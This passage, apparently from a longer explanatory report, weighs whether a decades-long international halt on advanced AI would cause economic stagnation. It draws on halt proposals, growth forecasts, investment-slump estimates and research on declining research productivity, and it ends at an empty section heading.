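# Stagnation and civilizational decline as costs of a decades-long AI halt

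## The proposals for a long halt and the stagnation objection

A long halt to AI development is a ban by governments, lasting twenty years or more, on building artificial intelligence more capable than what already exists. Supporters fear that machines much smarter than humans would escape human control and might well kill everyone. Critics who raise the stagnation objection point out that much of the world is aging and that many workforces will shrink. They argue that a world that gives up advanced AI for decades will grow slowly or stop growing, struggle to pay for its old people, and end up more exposed to catastrophe than before.

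In these proposals, "advanced AI" means general systems well beyond those of 2026 that can do most research and other work without people. Most proposals would allow narrow AI, which engineers build for one kind of task, such as reading medical scans. A halt differs from a slowdown, which limits the pace of AI progress but still lets capabilities rise.

### Who proposes a halt, and for how long

In *A Narrow Path*, staff at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep people in control of AI, look for a response to the risk of extinction that would hold for at least twenty years. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) in that time. International bodies would then keep the controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. The final step would be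 the scientific groundwork for powerful AI that people can control, including a way to measure intelligence. The ban itself covers only superintelligence, and the plan's introduction, which a forum *Linkpost* reproduces, describes most AI development as beneficial. Whether the plan amounts to a halt therefore depends on how far below superintelligence the regulators draw their line. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the group's founder, Miotti (2026), now asks for a ban with no stated end date. He wants governments to act soon because the hardware needed may become too small to monitor within a few years.

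Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more pessimistic. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their thesis. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would prevent superintelligence "for as long as necessary". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reads this as a treaty of unlimited duration, but adds that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

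MIRI's governance team developed the idea in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which discusses postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. Their main reason is that nobody knows how hard alignment is, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so governments should prepare for a long pause and shorten it if things go well. They would also use the time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, which would remain problems even if alignment turned out to be easy.

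The proposals set no end date but include suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions, among them a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, the signatories would hold a review conference every three years, and a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to prevent it from keeping the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A halt on these terms could last ten years or fifty, which matters a good deal for the stagnation objection because most of the costs it is based on grow with time.

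### What a halt would freeze

The MIRI proposals would restrict both the computation used to train a model and the research that makes training more efficient or effective. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

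Under this ceiling, new general models would have to use much less computation than two models that were already public in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much as the treaty would permit, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. However, Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make even a model at the ceiling more capable by the time any treaty took effect.

The ban on research is meant to slow the fall in the computation needed to train capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single invention can also match years of this progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation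 needed about sevenfold by itself. The agreement would therefore restrict work on general-purpose training methods that are stronger or need less computation, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips and the ways of making them.

People could keep using existing models during the halt, and MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the permitted applications. The If Anyone Builds It draft would also let an international council approve, by a two-thirds vote, training runs above the ceiling for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

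How much existing AI stays in use may depend on when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone had trained a system that could substantially automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. That point may be close or already past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A halt that started now might have to restrict some systems that people already use.

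### Slowdowns

Amodei wants something much milder, which he calls pacing. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, outside evaluators with employee-level access would confirm that they had, and governments would try to coordinate limits on speed, first among democracies and then with China. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits, and rejected a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lost benefits are only one of its reasons, along with the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and Amodei's opinion that careful developers can build AI safely.

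The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a longer delay. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

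News reports have called this a pause, which is misleading if it suggests that the economy would stand still. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Millions or billions of such systems then work on alignment and most other problems. Output grows by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages a year. A payment to every citizen starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Even if one doubts these numbers, the stagnation objection hardly applies to Plan A, because advanced AI arrives early and only superintelligence is delayed.

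Alexander also gives reasons against waiting much longer. Arms treaties between rivals seldom last. The START agreements between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years by his count. Each side might also hide a small share of its chips and make slow progress in secret. Finally, alignment research reduces the danger from AI as it advances, but other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and collapsing fertility, keep building up until further delay does more harm than good. He puts that point at "decades and not centuries".

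### Growth, productivity and compounding

Arguments about the cost of a halt refer to both output and output per person. Output, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Output per person is that total divided by the population, and it is the usual rough measure of how well off people are. If output grows by 1 percent a year while the population shrinks by 1 percent, output per person grows by about 2 percent, but the economy from which the government pays its old debts grows by only 1 percent.

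Output can grow because more people work, or because they have more capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. Economists call what remains total factor productivity: output growth that labor and capital do not account for. It is the usual measure of technical progress, though it also picks up better management and plain errors of measurement. A common rule of thumb gives capital a weight of one third and labor two thirds:

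growth in output = growth in total factor productivity + ⅓ × growth in capital + ⅔ × growth in labor

In an economy where output and capital grow by 3 percent a year and labor by 1.5 percent, capital contributes one percentage point of growth and labor another, which leaves one point for total factor productivity. If the workforce instead shrank by 1.5 percent a year and nothing else changed, labor would subtract a point and output would grow by only 1 percent. In practice capital would probably grow more slowly too, since each new machine adds less when there are fewer people to run it. Over the long run growth depends mostly on productivity, which is why people who worry about a halt worry so much about research.

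Growth compounds, so small differences in growth rates become large differences in income. Income per person doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and in about 70 years at 1 percent. After twenty years, the faster economy is 49 percent richer than when it started and the slower one 22 percent richer. After fifty years, the figures are 169 percent and 64 percent. At the rates in Plan A, the gaps become absurdly large very quickly. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years.

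In this debate, stagnation means near-zero growth in output per person for decades. Growth of 1 percent a year is slow growth rather than stagnation, and much of the disagreement is about which of the two a halt would cause.

### The objection step by step

Put as an argument with numbered premises, the objection runs:

1. Without advanced AI, growth fades. Research yields less for each person who does it, and there will be fewer people to do it.
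2. Aging makes slow growth unaffordable. Pensions and health care take a rising share of what a shrinking workforce produces.
3. The restrictions harm more than AI. Controls on chips and algorithms spread to the rest of computing and to the sciences that rely on it, and a temporary ban may turn into a permanent one.
4. Stagnation raises the long-run risk of catastrophe. A world that stays as it is remains exposed to nuclear war and pandemics, with less to spend on preventing them.
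5. Nothing else can fill the gap, whether existing AI, narrow AI or ordinary policy.
6. So the halt costs more than it saves.

The conclusion also requires an estimate of how much danger from AI the halt would remove. Someone could accept all five premises and still favor a halt if they thought superintelligence very likely to kill everyone. The premise about catastrophe is especially important here because it means that human survival is at risk with or without a halt. Without that premise, the objector has to weigh lower incomes against human survival, which is a hard argument to win.

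People who make this argument emphasize different parts of it. Bostrom focuses mainly on death and danger. He writes that about 170,000 people die every day and that the ongoing risk to humanity's existence "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies appear. He compares the world to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation, and his timing model usually favors a delay of a few years at most. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on growth. It argues that if AI can replace human labor, it will come to drive nearly all growth, and anyone who claims to favor all technology except AI will then be opposing almost all of it. The essay adds that our ancestors gave up the world they knew for prosperity, and that we should be glad to make the same trade.

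One commenter on that essay rejected its first step, arguing that if AI were frozen at its 2027 level, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as businesses adapted existing systems to robotics and other uses. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they hold that racing towards superintelligence is worse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between theirs and the objectors'. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI a good deal, even if that delayed benefits to people alive now and to humanity's long-term security. But he wants advocates to admit that the trade-offs are real, and he allows that the balance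 could tip against the forms of restraint actually available even while a significant risk from AI remains.

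## How much economic growth a halt would forgo

People who warn that a halt would bring stagnation may mean any of four things. The mildest is that incomes keep growing at their usual pace but end up lower than advanced AI would have made them. The second is that incomes grow by only half a percent or one percent a year. The third is zero growth, which is stagnation in the strict sense and leaves children no better off than their parents were. The worst is that output per person shrinks, leaving children worse off than their parents were.

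The table shows how far these outcomes diverge for someone whose income starts at 1.

| Growth per year | Income after 20 years | Income after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 2.21 |
| 4.5% | 2.41 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 45 |

If a halt kept growth at 2 percent when 4.5 percent was possible, then after forty years people would be more than twice as rich as they are today but would have 38 percent of what they could have had. Supporters of a halt tend to cite the first comparison, and opponents the second.

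The cost of a halt is therefore the difference between the economy's path with advanced AI and its path under a halt, so estimating it requires a forecast of each. Economists disagree widely about the path with advanced AI. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) found forecasts that AI would add anything from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade.

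### Forecasts of growth with advanced AI

Dario Amodei, who wants to pace AI but not stop it, has said that AI could raise economic growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite this and several wilder predictions, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. They believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but doubt that it will turn into output so quickly.

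Moll and Imas first advise estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and only then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, though they would win that bet even if growth reached 12 percent and Amodei turned out to be right.

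They say explosive growth is possible in theory. But double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. AI has to automate work quickly and across the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on the things it automates. Somebody has to buy all the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. AI also has to automate research, so that technology advances explosively.

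Others at Amodei's company are more cautious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, because the physical world resists digital change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), works out what would have to be true for growth to be low or high. It assumes that the American economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

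| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | over 120% |
| Share of AI's tasks done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Growth in output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

So the top of Amodei's range requires AI to do almost half of today's office and professional work within about four years. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which leave out robots and stop at 2030, and they think they have probably underestimated how much AI will speed up research. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version of the paper, some of the economists who reviewed the paper considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the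 modest one understates what the data already show.

In the extreme scenario, total wages in 2030 are only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, because almost all of the added income goes to the owners of capital. Unless governments taxed and redistributed that income, a halt would cost most workers much less than the growth rate suggests.

At the low end, the economist Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth, though he calls this "very much a guess". Even that increase would make people 22 percent richer after forty years of growth at 2.5 percent instead of 2.

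A still lower estimate, now mostly outdated, came from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who projected in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71 percent in total over ten years. As Shenk explains, Acemoglu divided work into easy tasks, where the steps are simple and success is easy to measure, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a patient's cough or teaching a class of teenagers. He expected AI to learn the easy tasks quickly but only to imitate average human performance on the hard ones, so he estimated that it would affect just 5 percent of output.

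AI has since done things that fit neither category. Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check the proof, but the steps to it were not simple. Still, Acemoglu's estimate has held up better than his reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America's economists in May 2026 put AI's effect so far at about 0.1 percent, compared with global growth of 3.5 percent, though they thought the eventual boost could be ten times as large.

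### Bottlenecks

Cowen and Amodei disagree more about what happens to the rest of the economy when some kinds of work become very cheap than about how capable AI will be. Cowen writes that if AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, patients won't get ten times as many drugs, because regulators still have to approve them. In other settings, the weakest member of a team sets the pace, and that member will increasingly be the human. People also spend a growing share of their income on things machines don't make cheaper, such as schooling and care, so the slow parts of the economy come to dominate it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

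Some of these obstacles are matters of policy. The bank Goldman Sachs projects that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, project barely half a point. Shenk traces this gap to a disagreement about institutions. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans, for example, has to deal with device regulators, insurers and liability law. The OECD's economists expect such obstacles to last, but Goldman's expect investors to find a way around them.

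Economists measure how serious a bottleneck is by the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily an economy can replace one kind of work with another. If the elasticity is below 1, the two kinds are complements, and more of one is not much use without more of the other. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks, though published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

A toy economy in which labor is the only cost shows what that value implies. If machines do a share *s* of the work for nothing, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

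1 / (1 − *s*)²

The exponent is 1 divided by one minus the elasticity. Output roughly doubles when machines do 30 percent of the work, quadruples when they do half, and is a hundred times as large when they do 90 percent. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so a halt at partial automation would forgo most of it.

The same formula explains how people who expect similar technology can predict such different growth rates. A doubling of output adds about 3.5 points a year to growth if it is spread over twenty years, and about 15 if it takes five. In a model from Epoch AI, a research group well known for high forecasts, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These rates are not so far from the 15 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI has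 automated a similar share of tasks. The larger disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to automate that many tasks, and whether companies and regulators will allow it.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that growth in rich countries has stayed near 2 percent a year because machines accumulate faster than workers but still need workers. If machines could replace people throughout production, they could also build more machines, so the supply of workers would no longer limit growth and capital could drive it alone.

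In growth accounting with a fixed workforce, long-run growth equals productivity growth divided by one minus the weight of capital. If capital has a weight of one third and productivity grows by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1.5 percent a year. If machines did all the work and capital's weight rose to 95 percent, with land and other natural resources accounting for the rest, the same productivity growth would produce output growth of 20 percent a year.

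Trammell and Korinek add that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. They therefore think a period of very fast growth will probably come sooner or later. Moll and Imas say nothing about the economy of 2080, so even if they are right about the next fifteen years, a forty-year halt could still forgo such a period.

The loss also depends on how long an AI boom would last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that some inventions, like the light bulb, raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them. Output stays higher afterwards, but growth returns to its old rate. If AI raised growth to 4.5 percent for fifteen years and growth then fell back to 2 percent, income after forty years would be 3.2 times today's, compared with 5.8 times if the faster growth continued.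 A halted society growing at 2 percent throughout would have about 70 percent of the lower figure.

### Growth in the halted world

Growth under a halt is easier to forecast than growth without one, but it is also easy to get wrong because existing AI would remain in use. Anthropic's economists estimated that existing models alone could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth over a decade, TIME reported.

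*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organization RAND, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It simulates the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times. Economic growth averages 1.8 percent a year with no AI and 2.0 percent when AI only assists people. When AI agents work and do research by themselves, and firms can make as many copies as their computers will run, mean growth is 5.8 percent a year and the median is 4.6 percent.

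On average, the economy with agents ends up about 3.6 times as large as the economy with tools, but a few runs in which output grows explosively pull that average up. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.65 times as large, which is probably the better number to remember. Many of the inputs are guesses. Sytsma assumes one agent can do the work of one to ten people, calls that range highly speculative, and sets no explicit limit on energy. In 2 percent of the runs, the economy with tools grows faster.

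A halt would not exactly match Sytsma's world with tools. The tools in that world raise researchers' output by 10 to 90 percent, and general models frozen at today's level might raise it by less. But some of today's models already work without much help. Korinek and colleagues cite data in which about three quarters of the use of Anthropic's models through its programming interface looks like delegation, where the user hands over a task and the model carries it out.

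Sytsma also estimates that, to make up for the growth lost through 2045, staying with tools would have to bring other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual output. This estimate assumes that somebody has already solved the alignment problem. If nobody has, some of the lost growth would not be available even without a halt.

Faster growth may also come with more danger. Sytsma summarizes an argument to this effect by Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios. Growth stays fairly modest and people stay in control if AI progress still needs human labor, but explosive growth and a loss of control both become real possibilities if AI can multiply its own research effort. A halt would therefore forgo the most growth in the cases where its supporters have the best reason to want one.

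### The slump when investment stops

Besides its effects over decades, a halt would cause trouble within months, because companies are spending enormous sums on data centers. Commentators often calculate how much of recent American growth comes from this spending, subtract it, and conclude that the economy would be weak without it.

Estimates of how much growth a halt would forgo depend heavily on how they treat imports, which don't count towards a country's output. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $60 million of that pays for foreign chips, only $40 million enters American output. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* reports the research firm's view that much of the hardware comes from abroad. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off American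 growth, or roughly a seventh if the economy is growing at 2 percent a year. Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment, would probably suffer more.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the blogger Yglesias (2026) makes the more basic objection that subtracting data centers from growth wrongly holds the rest of the economy fixed. The resources that now go into AI would not otherwise sit idle. The electricians could wire houses or factories, and the lenders could finance something else. This is surely right over a few years, but it is less reassuring for the first few months, because workers and money take time to move.

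A treaty would also do more economic damage than the pullback Capital Economics considers. Its economist Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely because data centers take a long time to build, and developers will finish the current ones if demand for AI services stays firm. Under a halt, people could still use existing models, so some of that demand would survive, but data centers meant for training larger models would immediately lose their purpose. AI companies' shares would presumably crash. Brown lists falling share prices as a risk, because people who feel poorer spend less, and restrictions on data centers as a separate risk. So 0.3 points looks like a low estimate for a halt.

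Some of this slump may happen even without a halt. EconoTimes reports that Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028. Governments may well refuse a halt for fear of a crash, but even a bad one would account for little of what a forty-year halt costs. Losing 0.3 percentage points of growth for two years leaves output 0.6 percent lower. A recession that permanently lowered output by 5 percent would cost about as much as two and a half years of ordinary growth.

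### Growing at 1 percent when 5 was possible

If a society grows at 1 percent a year under a halt, after forty years it will be 49 percent richer than when the halt began. If it would have grown at 5 percent a year with advanced AI, it would instead have been seven times as rich as when the halt began. The society still grows under the halt, so it is unclear whether this counts as stagnation.

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Collison, 2025), podcast host John Collison suggested to Amodei that the big risk might be slowing AI down a little too much and missing out on a lot of human welfare. Amodei replied that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. A person who dies for lack of a cure loses just as much whether or not the economy is growing.

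The forecasts for advanced AI show how much people would give up under a halt. The stagnation objection is about something worse, that a halted society would struggle to support its old people and become more exposed to catastrophe. Those harms depend mainly on how fast the society actually grows. Whether 1 percent growth is enough to pay for pensions, for example, doesn't depend on whether AI would have brought 3 percent or 30. To show that a halted society would decline, an objector has to argue that growth without advanced AI would fall too low to sustain it.

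If one country left the halt and grew at 5 percent a year while the others stayed at 1 percent, after forty years its economy would be almost five times the size of one that started out equal but stayed in the halt. People in the slower economy could then compare themselves with a real country instead of a hypothetical one, and they might well call their own situation stagnation even though they were richer than their parents.

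## Declining research productivity

The main reason to expect growth to fade without advanced AI is that each researcher seems to produce less progress than before. Research productivity is the growth rate produced by research divided by the number of effective researchers. If a thousand researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes two thousand to do the same, research productivity has halved.

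The stagnation objection holds only if falling research productivity slows growth within decades. If growth took three centuries to fade, that would hardly count against a forty-year halt.

### Counting researchers and results

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of some measure of progress with the research effort behind it. The paper calculates the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. A company that spends $10 million a year on research when such workers earn $100,000 therefore has 100 effective researchers, regardless of how many it employs.

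Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their conclusion, puts the implied fall in research productivity at 7 percent a year. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues also found that progress in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease took more and more research.

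Across the American economy, research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity has therefore halved about every 13 years. If this decline continued for forty years, each researcher would contribute 12 percent as much to growth as today, and the country would need about 8.4 times as many researchers to keep growth steady.

To keep economic growth at its present rate, the number of researchers would have to rise by 5.5 percent a year. According to *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023), research employment grew by only 2.1 percent a year in the United States between 2002 and 2014, and by 0.5 percent in Japan. At the American rate, there would be 2.3 times as many researchers after forty years, and economic growth would have fallen to about a quarter of its present rate. This estimate is too pessimistic because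 it assumes that research productivity keeps falling just as fast when discoveries slow down. A better estimate requires a theory of why research productivity falls.

### The idea production function

Economists usually describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

growth of *A* = *a* · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, *S* is the number of researchers, and *a* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is one half. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the stock grows. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth forever. If β is 3, every doubling of *A* divides research productivity by eight.

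For growth to stay constant, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so *S*^λ must grow exactly as fast as *A*^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, then *S*^λ grows at λ*n*, while *A*^β grows at β times the growth rate of *A*. Setting the two equal gives the long-run result:

growth of *A* = λ*n* / β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and researchers growing by 1 percent a year, the result is 0.33 percent a year, at which rate incomes take about 210 years to double. (Economists who use this model measure *A* so that it already includes the extra capital that better technology attracts, so income per person grows at the same rate.)

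In this result, the long-run growth rate does not depend on the share of the population that does research. If a country doubles that share, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, leaving people permanently richer. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same in a newer model that includes capital, where research intensity affects how rich a society becomes and how it gets there, but not its long-run growth rate. Since the share of researchers can't rise forever, long-run growth depends on population growth, and a shrinking population would eventually bring it to a stop.

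Research productivity falls at β times the rate of progress, so the estimate of β matters a great deal. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) reports a β of about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1, about 0.2 for Moore's law, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Moore's law is the most famous example of declining research productivity even though its β is the lowest of these. Chip researchers became less productive mainly because chip density grew so fast, by 35 percent a year, that even a β of 0.2 gives a fall of 7 percent a year.

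This also helps answer an objection in Equitable Growth's short post *Should-Read* to using constant percentage growth as the benchmark. The two-thousandth transistor on a chip is a smaller percentage gain than the second, but it is still one more transistor. The objection holds for chips, since each researcher was adding more transistors than ever, but not for the whole economy, where a β above 1 means that even equal absolute gains need more and more researchers.

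### Why past growth was faster

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, six times the rate in the example above. Jones explains the gap by splitting growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 | People can't study forever |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100 percent |
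| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Barriers can only fall to zero |
| Rising share of researchers | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100 percent |
| Growing population | 0.3 | None, while the population grows |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely. The others have raised incomes for more than half a century, but each must level off, and education already has. Americans averaged four years of schooling in 1900 and thirteen by the end of the century, and each extra year raised a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent. Since the 1990s, the shares of young people who finish high school and who finish a four-year college have barely changed.

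The share of people working in research could keep rising during a decades-long halt. In Jones's figures it grows by 2 percent a year, and forty more years of that would make it 2.2 times as large. American investment in research, software and entertainment has grown from about 1 percent of output in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, and if it rose in proportion to the share of researchers, it would reach about 13 percent. That would be expensive, but a rich country could afford it. If the research share and population both kept growing as before while the other three sources of growth stopped, incomes would still grow by 1 percent a year.

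Jones calls this accounting a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its split between population and the share of researchers assumes that λ/β is one third. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) estimated the ratio at 0.38 by dividing annual growth of 1.61 percent by the 4.2 percent annual growth in researchers. With that ratio, 1 percent annual growth in researchers would sustain growth of 0.38 percent a year, only slightly more than the 0.33 percent with a ratio of one third.

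Growth has already slowed, as the theory would lead one to expect. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022. Jones points out that productivity growth slowed even more in manufacturing, from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. Output is easiest to measure there, so this counts against some people's view that the slowdown appears in the statistics because they largely miss free services such as internet search.

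Other countries could make up some of the difference, since ideas cross borders. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and until recently few of their people could do research at the frontier. Women were only 12 percent of American inventors in 2020. If newcomers from these groups tripled the number of researchers worldwide over forty years, that number would grow by 2.8 percent a year, which is enough to sustain growth of 0.9 percent with a β of 3. This is the best reason I know of to doubt that a halt would soon end growth, though this increase, too, could happen only once.

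A forum post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but adds that people keep getting better at finding them. Over most of history the second effect outweighed the first, and growth sped up. However, population growth was also accelerating for much of that time, so the formula λ*n*/β also predicts the speedup. The historical record therefore gives little reason to expect growth to accelerate again if the workforce is shrinking.

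### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Critics object that Bloom and colleagues infer a growing scarcity of ideas from data on growth and research spending, without observing ideas themselves. If farmers stopped buying better seeds, for example, yields would stall and the method would wrongly show a fall in plant breeders' research productivity.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use census records of American firms since 1977 to examine separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still lead to growth. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, but patents per dollar of research rose. Earlier studies had found patents per researcher falling in the United States and other countries. Fort and colleagues find a similar decline among publicly listed companies, but those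 account for a shrinking share of patents.

Firms also get more from additional research than they used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents, and by 2016 it could expect about 39 percent more. Patents were still as strongly associated with growth in sales per worker as before. The part of that growth that patents don't explain fell, especially after 2002.

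Asterisk attributes the decline to markets. It cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity grows as fast as ever but that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. Nobody is sure why, but established companies or regulation may be keeping competitors out.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies keep many inventions secret and a patent can protect anything from a new drug to a slightly different hinge. Fort and colleagues partly address this by counting breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The number of breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period they studied, then plummeted and began to recover, so the trend was neither a simple decline nor steady progress.

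A more serious difficulty is that Fort and colleagues measure what a patent does for the firm that owns it, while ideas matter for growth mostly because other people can use them. They concede that growth may have slowed partly because firms benefit less from each other's ideas. If so, a patent is worth less to the economy than it used to be, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find.

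More generally, the answer depends on the measure used. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they do not move together. For a society that has halted AI, the dispute matters more to the remedy than to the forecast. Governments could restore growth without AI if markets are at fault, but better competition policy would help only for a while if ideas are running short.

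### Less disruptive papers and patents

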